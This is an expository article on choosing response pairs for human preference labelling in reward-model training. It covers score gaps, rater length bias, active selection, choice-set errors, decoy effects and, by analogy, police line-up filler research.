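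Researchers disagree about whether pairs with small or large score gaps train better models. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues for small gaps because they lead to larger updates in training. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports an experiment with three sets of 5,000 pairs, with score gaps of at least 3, exactly 2 and exactly 1. The pairs with larger gaps consistently produced better models. Language models had assigned the scores, and the paper attributes the result to occasional scoring mistakes, which can easily reverse the order of a close pair.

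These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different gaps. The case for small gaps is about the gap that the model in training currently assigns to a pair, while the three sets of 5,000 used the gap that a judge assigned. The model can get a pair wrong even when the better response is obvious to a judge. Such pairs are especially valuable, because the label is reliable and the model can learn from it.

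### When raters settle close pairs by length or style

Raters who see no difference in quality often choose by some other feature, whereas the case for close pairs assumes that they choose at random. Suppose two answers are equally good and raters pick the longer one 70% of the time. The information per label is 0.21, close to the maximum, but it concerns the appeal of length. The fitted reward model gives the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. The standard error of that bonus is 0.22 with 100 labels and 0.02 with 10,000, so collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. If the raters had guessed at random, the bonus would have shrunk towards zero as labels accumulated.

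The reward model can then apply the bonus everywhere, so a longer answer that is 0.5 worse in quality scores 0.35 higher. If the raters had mostly seen pairs with an obvious winner, and ignored length in those, the bonus would have been much smaller. A designer who picks close pairs because they are informative therefore also picks the pairs where this bias is strongest.

Some instructions produce the same pattern. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* instructed the raters in its audit to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses were otherwise tied. This rule is sensible for any one pair, but it means that labels on close pairs reflect presentation unless the rater uses the tie option.

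The better outputs in *JudgmentBench* (2026) tended to be longer, which makes the effect of length on raters' preferences hard to measure. The researchers regenerated the worse output in 300 comparisons to reverse which was longer, then had returning raters judge the new pairs. Under a simplifying assumption, they estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the raters' original above-chance preference for the better output. For example, if raters had picked the better output 80% of the time, length would be associated with about 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance. The researchers caution that this association isn't necessarily a bias.

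### Active selection, step by step

Active selection uses the reward model's current uncertainty to decide which pairs raters see. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original RLHF method kept several reward models and sent raters the comparisons on which those models disagreed most. A current version, from Melikidze and colleagues, starts with responses from 30 models to each prompt and repeats the following steps for each batch of prompts.

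1. Score every candidate with several small networks that share one frozen language model, and take the average as the estimated score.
2. Estimate the uncertainty of each score from the spread among those networks.
3. Choose two responses for each prompt, using the scores and the uncertainties.
4. Collect a label for each chosen pair.
5. Refit the networks on all the labels so far, and move on to the next batch.

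Methods differ most in the third step. Suppose the estimated scores are 2.0 ± 0.3 for response A, 1.8 ± 0.3 for B, 0 ± 0.5 for C and 1.2 ± 1.0 for D. If we simplify by adding two responses' uncertainties to get the uncertainty of the gap between their scores, four reasonable rules give four different pairs.

| Rule | Pair chosen | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest estimated gap | A and B | The scores differ by only 0.2 |
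| Greatest uncertainty | C and D | The uncertainties add up to 1.5 |
| Uncertainty minus gap | B and D | 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7, the highest result |
| Largest plausible gap | A and C | The gap could be as large as 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8 |

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) propose subtracting the estimated gap between two responses from the uncertainty about it. The gap between A and C could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8, and although that range is wide, A is better throughout it. The gap between B and D runs from −0.7 to 1.9, so either could be better, and a label might settle which.

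Dropping each pair of responses once its winner is clear can save many labels. In an idealised case with 15 unrelated pairs, 14 have a gap of 1 between the two responses and the last has a gap of 0.1. A method that spreads labels evenly needs a number of labels proportional to 15 / 0.1², or 1,500, while one that drops settled pairs needs a number proportional to 15 + 1 / 0.1², or 115. These figures leave out constants and slowly growing terms, and they assume that rater errors are random, which is doubtful for close pairs.

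Every rule also depends on good estimates of uncertainty. Many methods replace the reward model with a simpler approximation near its current estimate, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's book with the same main title). Researchers haven't fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

### Whether active selection beats random pairs

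Pădurean and colleagues tested active selection with live human labels. They recruited 960 crowd workers, who compared answers to questions such as what to cook for dinner. Some saw actively chosen pairs and others saw random pairs from the same pool. After ten comparisons, the program picked a final response for each worker, who compared it with the language model's default response.

Among workers playing an assigned character, the final response won 89.2% of the time with active selection and 78.3% with random pairs. Among those following their own tastes, the figures were 85.8% and 76.7%. When workers judged images by their own tastes, the advantage was smaller (82.4% against 79.2% after 20 comparisons) and within the margin of error. However, finding one person's favourite is a different task from training a reward model for general use.

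Zhao and Jun trained reward models using human labels that Anthropic had already collected for HH-RLHF. They revealed the labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. Choosing pairs by uncertainty minus the gap produced more accurate reward models than choosing at random. Choosing the closest pairs lagged at first and nearly caught up later. On artificial data with simulated labels, the closest pairs did much worse than random ones because they all tested the same kind of difference, which left few labels for the other kinds. Because the human labels already existed, the experiment couldn't show whether raters become tired or careless when one hard pair follows another.

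Melikidze and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead of people. The table shows how much the trained models improved over the base model. For models trained with DPO, the improvement is averaged over four benchmarks, and for reward models it is measured on RewardBench 2. The team treats differences below 0.008 in the DPO column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as noise.

| How the pairs were chosen | Gain after DPO | Reward-model gain |
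|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One likely to be best, one likely to be worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Pairs of strong answers did worse than random pairs, apparently because the answers differed too little to learn from. Pairs with large gaps between the answers did best, and DPO produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 of them than with 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the results of the full original dataset. The judge scored each response separately on qualities such as truthfulness, so its mistakes on close pairs may differ greatly from those of a person comparing two texts side by side.

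*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from active selection over random pairs. The labels came from reward models and from models in the GPT-5 family. All the candidate responses were sampled from the model being trained, which had at most 7 billion parameters. Active selection chose the prompts for which the model's output was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the widest gap in the model's own implied scores. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Active selection helped mainly with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With one of the judges, that model's general ability fell by 9.55 points on average when pairs were random, and hardly changed with active selection. The random runs varied widely, and only some of them collapsed.

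Both teams looked for large gaps, so the difference in results may come from their pools of responses. Responses from thirty models of very different sizes differ more in quality than repeated samples from one model, and choosing carefully matters less when the candidates are all similar.

None of these experiments gave raters actively chosen pairs and then trained a general reward model on their answers, which is what most developers would want to do. Random pairs with the near-duplicates removed are therefore a sensible default for human labelling. A team that wants to try active selection can spend part of its labelling budget on it and compare the resulting reward model with one trained on random pairs. The test pairs should be random, because actively chosen ones would favour the model trained on similar pairs.

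### Matching on length and format

Pairing responses of similar length and format gives raters less chance to decide by those features when quality is close. The designer should measure these features directly, because text embeddings, a common tool for finding similar texts, are a poor guide to format. Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning but only 0.14 with those of form, which was not statistically significant. Simple counts did better on form, with correlations of 0.59 for the use of lists, 0.41 for length and 0.39 for headings.

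The openings of the responses are also worth checking. Lambert lists a bias in which the start of a response influences the rater's choice too much, and Qiu and colleagues found that standard openings differ far more between models than between responses from the same model.

The simplest way to match responses on length is to generate more than necessary and keep pairs that differ in length by no more than, say, 20%. Such pairs are easier to find among samples from one model. Asking a model to rewrite one response to the length of the other is quicker, but the rewrite may lose the detail that made the response better. For example, an answer about the risks in a rental contract may be long because there are several risks, and shortening it could leave some out.

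Matching every pair on length goes too far, because the labels then carry no information about length and don't constrain how the reward model treats it. Training against its scores may then make answers longer or shorter for no good reason. The designer can include some pairs with the same content at two lengths, where raters' choices show how much they value brevity. In the remaining pairs, the designer can balance length instead of matching it, so that each model's response is the longer one about half the time.

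### What the learner assumes about the set

To learn from a choice, a program has to assume what else the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plain pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

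The inference uses the first fraction of the Plackett–Luce formula, whose denominator sums over the whole set, so a wrong set gives a wrong denominator. Freedman and colleagues sort these errors into five classes, each labelled with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best option is in both the real set and the assumed one, and B if it is only in the assumed set. The number is 1 if the assumed set leaves out real options, 2 if it adds options that weren't available, and 3 if it does both. There is no class B1, because an assumed set that only leaves options out can't contain one that wasn't available.

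Simulated people showed a robot how to cross a small grid containing lava. Regret is the reward the robot loses by learning from the wrong set instead of the real one. The last column of the table shows how each class applies to preference labels.

| Class | Mean regret | Equivalent in a preference log |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | The log omits some of the rejected responses |
| A2 | −0.04 | The log includes a poor response that the rater never read |
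| A3 | −0.001 | The log replaces a rejected response with another poor one |
| B2 | 0.228 | The rater never scrolled down to the best response |
| B3 | 2.059 | The developer replaces lost responses with new, better ones |

The median regret was zero in every class. The high average for B3 came from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In these cases, the person chose the best route available to them, but it was the worst one in the assumed set. The robot therefore learned to prefer long routes through lava, the opposite of what the person wanted.

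The same error can occur when a log keeps only the chosen response. Image generators, for example, often show several pictures and record which one the user picks. Suppose a rater chose response B, with a true score of 1, over response A, with a true score of 0, and the log kept only B. To reuse the choice later, a developer replaces the missing response with three from a newer model, whose true scores are 2, 3 and 3. A rater would pick B from this set about 5% of the time, but the rebuilt record shows B as the winner. Training on it raises B's score and lowers the other three, so the reward model learns to favour whatever made the old responses worse. Substitutes from the old model would do less damage, because they resemble the response that B actually beat.

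Losing only some of the rejected responses can be harmless. If the log keeps the winner and one loser picked at random, and independence of irrelevant alternatives holds, the Bradley–Terry model still recovers the right gap between the two responses' scores. Each loser has the same chance of staying in the log, whichever response wins, so that chance cancels out of the odds of one response beating the other. It doesn't cancel if the loser is picked non-randomly, for example by always keeping the runner-up.

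Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set when in doubt, since that makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. Their simulated people always chose the best option available, and most of the sets were random, so the advice may not apply to real raters. Instead of guessing, a developer who controls the rating screen can log every response on it, each response's position, the model version that produced it, and whether the rater scrolled far enough to see it.

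## Added responses that shift the choice between the others

A response that almost nobody picks can still change how raters choose between the others. Most research on this is about shopping and gambling choices. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2018) lists three major context effects from economics: similarity, attraction and compromise.

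### Three context effects

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A gives eight useful steps in 400 words, and response B gives four in 100 words. Raters split evenly between them. The designer then adds a third response.

| Third response | How it compares | Effect | What happens to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps in 400 words, worded differently | As good as A | Similarity | It takes more of A's share than of B's |
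| Five steps in 400 words | Clearly worse than A, but still more thorough than B | Attraction | A gains on B |
| Twelve steps in 1,200 words | The most thorough and the longest | Compromise | A becomes the middle option and gains on B |

The similarity effect explains the earlier example from Xu and colleagues, where two detailed responses split the vote without any rater changing their mind. In the other two effects, some raters who would have picked B over A now pick A. The five-step response is a decoy, a filler that is clearly worse than one of the other options but not clearly worse than the rest. Researchers use "target" for the option that the decoy resembles and "competitor" for the other one.

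Regularity is the rule that adding an option never raises another option's share:

P(A chosen from the larger set) ≤ P(A chosen from the smaller set)

Regularity, the condition that adding a response never raises another response's share, is weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives, which fixes the odds between A and B. The similarity effect changes those odds without raising any response's share, so it breaks independence but not regularity. A compromise effect can do the same. Suppose A and B each have a 50% share, and adding a longer response changes the shares to 45% for A, 30% for B and 25% for the new response. The odds of A over B rise from 1 to 1 to 3 to 2, even though A's share falls. The Plackett–Luce model always obeys regularity, because each added response makes the denominator larger.

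### The experiment that broke regularity

In 1977, the psychologist Duncan Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no data had contradicted. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) then reported data that contradicted it, from a study in which 153 business students chose between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, types of film and television sets. Every option had two attributes. For example, one beer costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, while its competitor costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. The decoy, a third beer, costs $1.80 and has a rating of 40. Nobody should prefer it to the first beer, but it is cheaper than the second.

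Across the six products, adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The share rose in 18 of 24 cases, and students chose the decoy itself only about 2% of the time. Decoys that were worse than the target on its weak attribute, like the beer with a rating of 40, raised the target's share by 13 points. Decoys that were worse only on its strong attribute, such as a $2.20 beer with a rating of 50, raised it by 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

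Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. Comparing each student's two choices gave a much smaller effect. Students chose the target 56% of the time with the decoys and 53% without them. Huber and colleagues suggest that many students repeated their earlier choices.

They also considered why a decoy would work. A beer with a rating of 30 might make the difference between 50 and 70 look small. But lowering the decoy's rating from 40 to 30 did not strengthen the effect, so this can't be the whole explanation. People may also compare the options two at a time and choose the one with the most wins. The target beats the decoy and the other two comparisons could go either way, so only the target is sure to win one. Comparing the target with the decoy is also easiest, so someone who wants to save effort may base the whole choice on that comparison.

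### What a flawed copy does to the scores

In an example with invented numbers, raters split 50 to 50 between responses A and B. The designer then adds a flawed copy of A, and of the next 100 raters, 60 choose A, 38 choose B and 2 choose the copy. A's share has risen by ten points, which violates regularity. The implied score gap between A and B has risen from ln(50/50) = 0 to ln(60/38) = 0.46, though neither response has changed. A reward model fitted to the second set of choices would predict that A beats B 61% of the time as a pair, when the true figure is 50%.

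Asking for a full ranking doesn't help here. If the two raters who chose the copy put A second, A finishes above B in 62 of the 100 rankings, and splitting the rankings into pairs gives a gap of 0.49. Splitting worked for near-duplicates because they didn't change raters' opinions of the detailed and short responses, but a decoy changes how raters judge A and B.

Decoys can also get into a comparison set by accident. If a developer samples four responses from one model, one may well be a worse version of another. When this happens about equally often to thorough and brief responses, the shifts should partly cancel across prompts. The shifts would add up if a designer always made fillers by damaging the longer response, and the reward model would learn to score longer responses higher, a preference raters don't show when they see pairs.

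A developer could instead fit a model that takes the rest of the set into account. Pfannschmidt and colleagues give each option a score of its own plus the average support it gets from the other options:

score of A in the set = own score of A + average over the other options of (support from that option to A)

In the invented example, A and B would have equal individual scores, and the copy's presence would put A 0.46 ahead. The developer could then train the language model on the individual scores alone. But the data must include A and B both with and without such copies to separate A's individual score from the copy's effect. Pfannschmidt and colleagues tested their models on geometric problems and on judging depth in images, so their results don't show that the method can remove a decoy's influence from human choices.

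### The replication dispute

The attraction effect became a standard example in marketing courses, but many later experiments failed to find it. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 38 studies for *The Limits of Attraction* and found the effect mainly when numbers described every attribute.

| How people learned about the options | Studies | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
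| Numbers plus pictures or words | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute seen, tasted or described without numbers | 27 | 0 |

In one study, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33. When the chances were shown as numbers, adding a third option as a decoy, a 28% chance of winning $30, raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When the chances were shown on a shaded wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it. People rarely picked the decoy in either version, so they had evidently noticed that it was worse than the $33 gamble.

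Some decoys seemed to hurt the option they resembled, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. When people tasted a diluted grape drink alongside normal grape and cherry, 39% chose normal grape, compared with 53% without the diluted drink, a difference just short of significance. Adding a spring water with a revolting brand name cut the share of an ordinary spring water from 70% to 52%, the only significant reversal among the 27 studies.

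Frederick and colleagues repeated an older experiment that gave each product a quality score along with a verbal description, and they found the attraction effect again. When they removed the scores and kept the descriptions, the effect disappeared. This is their most relevant finding for AI responses, because raters of those responses also usually see words without scores.

These null results don't prove that the effect is zero. Two of the studies had only 68 and 74 participants, too few to rule out a shift of ten points. In several others, about 10% of people chose the decoy. Some of them would otherwise have chosen the target, which makes the target's share harder to interpret.

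Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that the absence of the effect is often unsurprising, because a decoy has little influence when people care much more about something else or are unlikely to notice that one option is better than another in every way. He maintains that the effect is common in well-designed studies and in real purchases, especially where price is one of the attributes.

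Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, summarise the rest of the dispute. They list a 2014 paper by Yang and Lynn among those that reported inconsistent, weak or reversed effects. Huber and others answered the critics in 2014 by listing conditions under which the effect should fail, including strong prior preferences between the two main options and a decoy that people actively like or dislike. Trendl and colleagues then designed an experiment with real films that met all of these conditions, and in 2021 reported an effect of precisely zero.

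### When a decoy works

A decoy can shift choices even when the options are not described with numbers. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed people photographs of olive oil bottles and told them that bigger bottles cost more. When the photograph showed only two full bottles, 42.5% chose the big one. When it also showed a decoy, a big bottle that was only partly full, 69.9% chose the full big bottle. The analysis excludes people who picked a decoy, but only 24 of the nearly 1,500 participants did so. The effect persisted when the team added price tags and when they separated the decoy from its target.

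Brendl and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and earlier failures to the kind of attribute tested. People can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, but colours can't be compared that way. In their experiments, attributes without such visible ratios produced repulsion. They suggest that people may group two similar-looking options together, so that the worse one makes the better one less appealing.

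Another explanation, from Rath and colleagues, is that many supposed decoys were worse than both of the other options. Suppose people have to pick the largest rectangle. The target is 10 wide and 5 tall, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 tall, and the decoy is 8 wide and 5 tall. The decoy is as tall as the target but narrower, and it is wider than the competitor, so it looks like a proper decoy when width and height are compared separately. But the task is about area, and the decoy has 40 square units while the other two have 50 each. It loses to both, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

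To check this, Rath and colleagues first measured how easily people could tell that the decoy was worse than each of the other shapes. With rectangles, people were 8.5 percentage points more accurate when comparing the decoy with the target than with the competitor. With specially designed star shapes, the difference was 18 points. When people then chose from sets of three arranged in a triangle, only the stars produced an attraction effect.

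For AI responses, these findings suggest that the effect of adding a flawed copy of response A depends on the type of flaw. If the copy only leaves out three steps, it may still be about as good as B, so A is the only response that clearly beats another. If the copy tells the user to mix bleach with ammonia, it clearly loses to B as well, and should do little to shift choices toward A. If the copy contains an invented quotation, a rater who spots it may even start to distrust A because the two read alike. These are guesses by analogy with bottles and shapes, but they give a designer reason to expect shifts either toward A or away from it.

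### Search results and medical articles

Experiments on search results are closer to the rater's task because people judge texts. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed the logs of 841 search sessions from three earlier user studies. They looked for documents shown on a results page near a similar but much less relevant document (a decoy). People were more likely to click on these documents than on similar ones without a decoy, and found them more useful. In one of the datasets, people who knew less about the topic gave the documents with decoys higher usefulness scores.

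The decoys in these studies were not randomly assigned, so the comparison depends on how well the regression accounts for other differences. For example, near-copies may be more common among results about the main subject of a search, which people would click more anyway.

Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Eickhoff in which crowd workers judged how relevant documents were to a search. The workers saw one relevant document and two irrelevant ones, one much worse than the other. They tended to rate the better irrelevant document as more relevant when the much worse one, the decoy, was present. This is close to preference labelling because the workers were judging texts on an annotation screen, but relevance to a search is only a small part of what makes an AI response good.

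Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, ran a randomised experiment on three questions about Covid-19 treatments. They used data from 540 people without medical training, who read search results and rated the credibility of the articles they opened. The target was a misleading article whose summary the researchers had filled with details such as the number of trial participants. Some people also saw a decoy, which was an obviously false article on a similar subtopic, and the others saw an unrelated article instead. The table shows the target's average rating without and with the decoy. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

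| Group | Blood-pressure drugs | Hydroxychloroquine | Monoclonal antibodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 3.95 → 3.98 | 3.68 → 3.62 | 3.96 → 4.01 |
| Opened the decoy before the target | 3.95 → 4.44* | 3.68 → 3.82 | 3.96 → 3.82 |
| Opened all three main articles | 4.02 → 3.83 | 3.56 → 3.56 | 3.62 → 4.03* |
| No prior knowledge | 3.91 → 3.98 | 3.97 → 3.40* | 3.97 → 3.89 |
| Prior knowledge | 4.03 → 4.00 | 3.43 → 3.97* | 3.95 → 4.22 |

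Across all sessions, the decoy had no significant effect on any of the three topics. Liu and He note that many participants never opened it, and they interpret the subgroup results as a decoy effect that depends on context. Four of the twelve subgroup differences are significant, which is more than chance would usually produce, but one is in the opposite direction from a decoy effect. On hydroxychloroquine, the decoy raised the target's rating among people with prior knowledge and lowered it among those without. That pattern is also hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding of higher ratings among people who knew less.

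The first subgroup's results need particular caution because its figures without the decoy are the same as those for all sessions. This suggests that Liu and He filtered only the group that saw the decoy by what people opened. People who read the top result first may rate articles differently from those who don't. The experiment also measured ratings of one article at a time, and a decoy could change a choice between two articles without changing either rating much.

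None of these experiments had people choose between AI responses, so the size and direction of the shift are uncertain for preference labelling. Showing two responses at a time avoids the problem. A designer who wants larger sets can measure the shift on their own task.

### Testing the same pair with and without a third response

The simplest test gives some raters A and B, and gives others A, B and a flawed copy of A. A random draw decides which version each rater sees, and the positions on the screen are random too. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's shares in the two versions, the number of raters needed for each version is about:

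*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% requires 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 raters per version and 770 in total. Detecting a 20-point shift would require about 90 per version, and a 5-point shift about 1,560.

Few teams would collect 770 labels on one pair, but they can spread that number over many pairs. For example, 20 raters could each judge 40 pairs, half with the flawed copy and half without. If each pair appears equally often in both versions, this gives 400 labels per version. The analysis has to allow for each rater's habits and for differences between pairs. A decoy may help its target in some pairs and hurt it in others, which would leave the average effect near zero, so it's worth looking at different kinds of flaw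 separately.

Asking the same raters to judge both versions takes fewer people. When the students in Huber and colleagues' experiment chose again, they switched between target and competitor in about a fifth of their choices. With that much switching and a net shift of 10 points, about 155 raters would be enough. But raters who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would hide part of the effect. This probably happened with those students.

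A third design drops the plain pair and adds a flawed copy of A for one group and a flawed copy of B for the other. Brendl and colleagues did this in several experiments. If each copy moves the choice by 10 percentage points towards its original, A gets 60% in one group and 40% in the other, and about 95 raters per group are enough to detect the difference. Everyone reads three responses, so extra reading time can't explain the result. However, this design doesn't show what raters would have chosen from the plain pair.

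The designer should decide beforehand how to count raters who pick the copy. Frederick and colleagues counted such people as choosing the competitor when the target's share rose, and as choosing the target when it fell. This cautious rule makes it harder to claim that the added option changed the choice between the other two.

Finding no difference does not rule out a small shift. With 385 raters per version and A chosen 50% of the time in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +7 points. A 5-point shift could easily go unnoticed, and it would put a false gap of 0.2 between two equally good responses.

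## How filler similarity affects accuracy and confidence

When a decoy moves raters from one good response to another, we often can't tell whether the labels have become better or worse. In laboratory studies of police line-ups, researchers can tell whether a witness chose correctly, because they staged the crime and know who committed it. They have also spent decades studying how to choose fillers.

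### How a line-up works

In a typical photo line-up, a witness sees one suspect and at least five fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. The suspect may or may not be the culprit. The witness either picks someone or says that the culprit isn't there.

Fillers protect an innocent suspect because a witness who guesses may pick a filler instead. If the police show only the suspect's photo, a witness who is determined to pick someone will pick the suspect. With six photos, a guess lands on the suspect one time in six, and otherwise on a filler, whom nobody will prosecute. This only works if the suspect doesn't stand out. If the witness described a man with a beard and only the suspect and one filler have beards, a witness guessing between those two will pick the suspect half the time.

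*Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups* (Colloff, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of choosing fillers. Police in the United States usually look for people who resemble the suspect, and up to a third of departments want the closest resemblance they can find. The alternative is to choose people who fit the witness's description, whether or not they look like the suspect in other ways. Very similar fillers make a guilty suspect harder to recognise, though they may seem fairest.

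### Choosing the strongest impression

In signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, each option produces an impression whose strength varies randomly around an average. A witness's impression is how well a face matches memory, and a rater's would be how good a response seems. People pick the option with the strongest impression, so they make a mistake when random variation makes a worse option's impression stronger than the best one's.

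Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, calculated how often people choose correctly under this model:

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) × Φ(x)^(M − 1) dx

Here *M* is the number of options, and d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average strength of the best option's impression and that of the others. The first term is the normal probability density for the best option's impression having strength *x*. The second is the chance that all the other impressions are weaker than *x*. The integral adds up the product of the two over all values of *x*. The table shows the results for a d′ of 1.

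| Options | Correct choices | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 33% |
| 4 | 55% | 25% |
| 6 | 45% | 17% |

The person is equally good at telling the options apart in every row, so accuracy on sets of different sizes can't be compared directly. Someone who picks the best of four 60% of the time has a d′ of about 1.15, which corresponds to 79% accuracy on pairs. This conversion assumes the other three options are equally good and the noise in their impression of each option is independent.

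The model is closely related to Bradley–Terry, the model behind most reward models. If the noise follows a slightly lopsided distribution called the Gumbel, instead of a normal distribution, picking the strongest impression gives exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities. With two options, these are the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

The model also predicts that a very poor filler barely affects accuracy. Suppose a rater compares two responses with a d′ of 1, and a designer adds a third that is three standard deviations below the weaker one. The filler makes the strongest impression in fewer than one in 400 trials, so the rater still picks the better response about 76% of the time.

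### Fillers who fit the description but look unlike the suspect

Colloff and colleagues tested whether fillers who fit the description should otherwise look like the suspect. They made a video of a white man stealing a laptop and collected 328 photos of other men who fitted his description. Online workers rated how similar each man looked to the thief. The man with the middle rating became the innocent suspect, and workers then rated the other 327 for similarity to him. The team sorted these 327 fillers into low, medium and high similarity groups of 109, once by similarity to the thief and once by similarity to the innocent suspect.

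Each participant watched the video and saw one line-up of six photos, which included either the thief or the innocent suspect. The five fillers came at random from one of the three groups. In the first experiment, the team chose fillers by their similarity to whichever suspect was in the line-up. After two repeats of the experiment, they had usable data from 10,559 people.

Participants picked the thief more often when the fillers looked less like him. Colloff and colleagues reported an increase of about 10%. The test statistics suggest that most of it came from replacing very similar fillers with moderately similar ones, and the step from those to dissimilar fillers was only just significant (p = 0.043). Participants picked the innocent suspect about equally often in all three conditions.

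The second experiment, with 9,173 people, changed only the line-ups without the thief. In those line-ups, the fillers now had low, medium or high similarity to the thief instead of to the innocent suspect. Real police couldn't do this, because when their suspect is innocent they don't know what the culprit looks like. Participants again picked the thief more often when the fillers were dissimilar, but now they also picked the innocent suspect more often. Overall, they were worse at telling the thief from the innocent suspect with dissimilar fillers than with similar ones, the reverse of the first experiment.

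### Why the model predicts both results

Colloff and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model in which a face has 20 features, each with five possible settings. The witness remembers all 20 of the culprit's features and describes five of them to the police. Everyone in the line-up matches those five. A guilty suspect also matches the other 15, for a total of 20. An innocent person has a one-in-five chance of matching each of the other 15, so they match three of those on average, for a total of about eight.

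Each match adds 1 to the average strength of the impression, and each of the 20 features adds noise with a variance of 1, so the total has a standard deviation of √20, or 4.47. The guilty suspect's average strength is 12 higher than a filler's, which gives a d′ of 12 / 4.47, or 2.68.

Suppose similar fillers match the guilty suspect on six of the 15 undescribed features, and dissimilar fillers match him on none. His d′ falls to 2.01 with similar fillers and rises to 3.35 with dissimilar ones, which is why dissimilar fillers help witnesses recognise him.

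The police can't learn anything about the culprit from an innocent suspect's undescribed features, so choosing fillers who resemble or differ from the suspect on those features doesn't change how many match the culprit's on average. A filler who copies all 15 of these features also copies the suspect's three chance matches with the culprit. A filler who differs from the suspect on all 15 loses those three matches, but on each of the other 12 he has one of the four remaining settings, and so a 1/4 chance of matching the culprit. That gives an average of 12 × 1/4 = 3 matches.

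Choosing fillers by their resemblance to the culprit changes how well the fillers match the witness's memory, but not how well the innocent suspect matches it. The innocent suspect has three more matches than dissimilar fillers, so he stands out, but three fewer than similar fillers. Hacker and Ratcliff's formula uses these differences to calculate the chance that each suspect makes the strongest of six impressions, assuming the noise in each impression is independent.

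| Fillers | Guilty suspect | Innocent suspect, fillers chosen by similarity to him | Innocent suspect, fillers chosen by similarity to the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 76% | 17% | 6% |
| Chosen without regard to similarity | 90% | 17% | 17% |
| Dissimilar | 96% | 17% | 34% |

Real witnesses pick suspects less often than this because their memories are imperfect and they can reject the whole line-up, but the pattern matches both experiments.

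The feature counts don't fully explain why discrimination got worse in the second experiment. With dissimilar fillers, the guilty suspect leads them by 15 matches and the innocent one by three. With similar fillers, the guilty suspect leads by nine and the innocent one trails by three. The difference between the suspects is 12 both times. Colloff and colleagues therefore also assume that witnesses discount features that everyone in the line-up shares, since these add noise without helping to identify anyone. They cite an earlier study in which the culprit had a black eye, as did both suspects. Witnesses were better at telling the guilty suspect from the innocent one when all the fillers had a black eye too.

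Other experiments also suggest that fillers can be too similar. *Modeling Face Similarity in Police Lineups* (Shen, Colloff and colleagues, 2022) reviews several in which very similar fillers made witnesses less likely to pick the guilty suspect and gave innocent suspects little or no extra protection. The case for choosing the least similar fillers is weaker. In their analysis of the first experiment, discrimination was better with dissimilar fillers than with very similar ones, but the middle group did not differ significantly from either. The experiment used only one video and one innocent suspect. The model predicts that dissimilar fillers would put an innocent suspect at greater risk if he looked like the culprit. Colloff and colleagues say their findings have no immediate implications for policy.

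### Why a poor filler might raise confidence

Shen and colleagues also compared several rules that witnesses might use to decide whether to pick someone and how confident to be. The results favoured a rule based on how far the strongest impression exceeds the average of the others. Suppose two options make impressions of 2 and 1, a difference of 1. Adding a filler with an impression of −3 lowers the average of the others to −1, which increases the difference to 3. Under this rule, the witness should make the same choice with more confidence. If confidence depended only on the strongest impression, the filler would make no difference to it.

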